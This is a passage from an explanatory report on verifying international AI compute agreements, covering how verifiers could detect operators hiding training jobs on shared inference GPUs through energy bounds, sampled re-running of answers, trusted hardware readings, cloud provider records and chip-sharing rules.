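A realistic assumption about the hidden work helps more. The 0.76 figure comes from multiplying zeros, which cannot train a model. Parts of a real language model, running mostly in 8-bit numbers, used at least 2.53 picojoules per operation. If hidden work needs at least that much energy and the verifier also re-runs the declared work, β falls to about 0.05, and training at 20% of capacity would be detectable. But the researchers measured only two arrangements of one model layer.

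The formula gives an upper limit on how much work an operator could hide. In tests, the researchers hid work equal to 19% to 41% of capacity while drawing no more energy than the declared work could have used. All the tests used compute-bound matrix multiplication as the declared work. Token generation depends heavily on memory, so its energy per operation probably varies more, and the limit for a real server could be higher.

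#### False token counts

An operator hiding training has a reason to overstate how many tokens it served. To explain the extra arithmetic in the 70-billion-parameter example, it would have to declare 14,400 tokens per second instead of 3,000, so 79% of the declared tokens would be false.

The verifier can check a random sample of records by running the declared model on the recorded prompts. *DiFR* (2025) describes a method that scores each token of the answer against a trusted copy of the model. The scores show whether the operator used the declared weights, numerical precision and sampling settings, allowing for small numerical differences between machines. If all records were equally long, and 79% were invented and would fail this test, a verifier who checked three at random would catch the operator 99% of the time. If only 1% were invented, the verifier would need to check about 300 records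 for a 95% chance of catching the operator.

A record can also pass when it represents less work than the operator claims. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that an operator might count the same work repeatedly, declare computations that never ran, or serve a model whose answers can be predicted with less work. It suggests limiting near-duplicates, inspecting the code, and checking intermediate results as well as final answers. According to the paper, declared but unused computations are the hardest of these to detect. Servers can also legitimately reuse stored results when prompts repeat, so even an accurate token count may overstate the arithmetic performed.

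A tap at the data center's boundary could hash requests as they arrive, which would prevent the operator from inventing outside requests later. But the hashes wouldn't show whether the requests came from real customers.

Re-running answers checks only the serving job. To find other jobs on the chip, the verifier could replay an hour of recorded requests on an identical chip with no other work and compare tensor activity. The replay would have to use similar batches, because batching affects how efficiently the server runs. If the operator's chip had much more activity than the replay, the extra might come from training. No known experiment has tested this with training and serving.

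If the rules permit some training, the verifier must also account for it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes re-running short segments of training between saved versions of the model, inside a data center that both sides trust. It estimates that this is one to five years from being feasible.

### Readings the operator can't falsify

Trustworthy readings prevent an operator from simply reporting false figures, though they don't separate the jobs on a shared chip. According to Monfared and colleagues, the H100 has no built-in sealed log, and someone with full control of the host can reset, forge or suppress its counters.

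Rahman and Tajdari set three conditions for using their classifier against an operator:

1. The monitoring software has to read the counters through a path the operator can't alter.
2. The hardware has to sign each report, and the report has to include a fresh number so that the operator can't reuse old readings from honest work.
3. The hardware has to check the monitoring software when it starts, so that the operator can't replace it with a version that labels everything as serving.

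On a partitioned chip, the reports must also cover every instance, without unexplained gaps. Numbering the reports would reveal any that are missing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests a secure counter to record any time the chip runs without approved firmware.

It also proposes certificates for individual workloads. The operator would declare whether each job was training or inference and where its weights and data were in memory, and protected system software would check the declaration. The chip could count the certificates so that the operator couldn't discard one.

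*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes adding a separate guarantee processor to AI hardware. This processor would issue verifiable receipts showing what data a job processed and how. Receipts could be especially useful when one process both trains and serves. The proposal leaves open how to ensure that a declared job doesn't include extra computation.

The main objection to all of these checks is that the operator has physical control of the protected hardware. Monfared and colleagues cite low-cost attacks that have already broken NVIDIA's confidential computing, and NVIDIA excludes advanced physical attacks from the threats it claims to stop. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that it would be enough for tampering to leave evidence, as in nuclear inspections, so treaty verification doesn't need tamper-proof hardware.

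A verifier could measure power without relying on the chip by putting its own probe on the power cables, a method that was 97% accurate on undisguised single jobs. But operators may not allow that much access. Kimpson and colleagues, in their study of facility power, expect real agreements to rely mostly on rack or facility meters that take around ten readings per second. A small training job on one shared chip would be very hard to detect with those meters.

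Such a meter could still test whether the chips' power readings are accurate. Rahman and Tajdari did something similar on a desktop computer, comparing the GPU's reported power with a smart plug's measurements during 49 workloads. If eight chips reported 4,800 W but the rack meter showed 5,600 W after allowing for other equipment, the verifier would have evidence of false readings without having to classify any job.

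### What cloud providers can check

When the suspect is a tenant, the cloud provider can act as the verifier or help one. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that providers secure AI systems, keep records, verify customers' activities and restrict customers who break the rules. Providers already have billing records and basic data on hardware use. The researchers think this is probably enough to recognize large training jobs and estimate their compute, but that checking details such as the training data would require access to the customer's code and data.

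A provider that rents out MIG instances would need to add up each customer's partitions across chips. Seven one-slice instances on seven different GPUs provide about as much computing as one whole GPU, but each might look insignificant on its own.

Ansari describes a proposal for providers to count each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings as the total approaches a threshold, without looking at the customer's data. A customer could still spread its work over several providers, so providers would also need to verify identities and share information.

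The size threshold affects how much this check can reveal. The revoked US Executive Order 14110 covered clusters with a capacity above 10^20 operations per second and network links faster than 100 gigabits per second. Reaching that capacity takes about 100,000 H100s at their 16-bit peak, so such a threshold would miss small fine-tuning jobs on shared chips.

The arrangement also fails when the provider is the AI developer or depends on it commercially. Heim and colleagues want the rules to cover a company's internal use of its own data centers. There, the provider is also the operator under investigation, so another party has to check its records.

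### Rules on sharing itself

A regulator could also make verification easier by restricting how operators share chips. For example, it could require them to declare their MIG layout and state the purpose of every instance. As long as MIG stayed on, the verifier would have separate activity readings, and hidden jobs would be limited in size.

The verifier would need a signed record of every change to the layout, but the H100 lacks the sealed log needed to protect that record. The rule would also have to forbid undeclared training within an instance.

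A stricter rule would reserve each whole chip for one declared use. Any training on a serving chip would then break the rule, and when operators comply, the verifier would have only one job to classify on each chip. The verifier would still need to detect operators who broke the rule.

With exclusive use, operators would lose some of the capacity they now gain by sharing. In *DeltaServe*'s tests, reserving one of the four GPUs for training instead of sharing them all reduced training by 17% to 44%, though the job on the reserved GPU was probably inefficient.

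Operators could keep some of that capacity if the rule let a chip change its declared use but required each use to last at least an hour. In the irregular services that *ModelLess* studied, free windows longer than an hour made up about 28% of all GPU time. Operators could use only part of that for training because they can't know in advance how long each window will last. A regulator concerned mainly with large training runs could require exclusive use only for chips in large, fast-linked clusters, which would leave small operators free to share theirs.

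### What is available now

Ansari rates provider records as usable now, identity checks as near-term, and tamper-resistant metering on the chip as needing research and development. The table separates methods that work on current hardware from those that are still proposals or need more testing.

| Check | Available on current hardware | Proposed or unfinished |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Memory readings and a tested way to fill an H100's memory | Error rates, and tests beside training |
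| Traffic | PCIe and NVLink counters that the operator controls | Network taps that both sides trust |
| Declared work | Re-running sampled answers | A reliable total for all work on a shared chip |
| Trusted readings | External power probes, and confidential computing with known weaknesses | Protected counters, workload certificates and guarantee processors |
| Sharing rules | MIG and exclusive allocation | A protected history of layout changes |
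| Cloud providers | Billing and usage records | Identity checks coordinated between providers |

Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop full on-chip mechanisms. Getting enough of the new chips into use would take about four more years.
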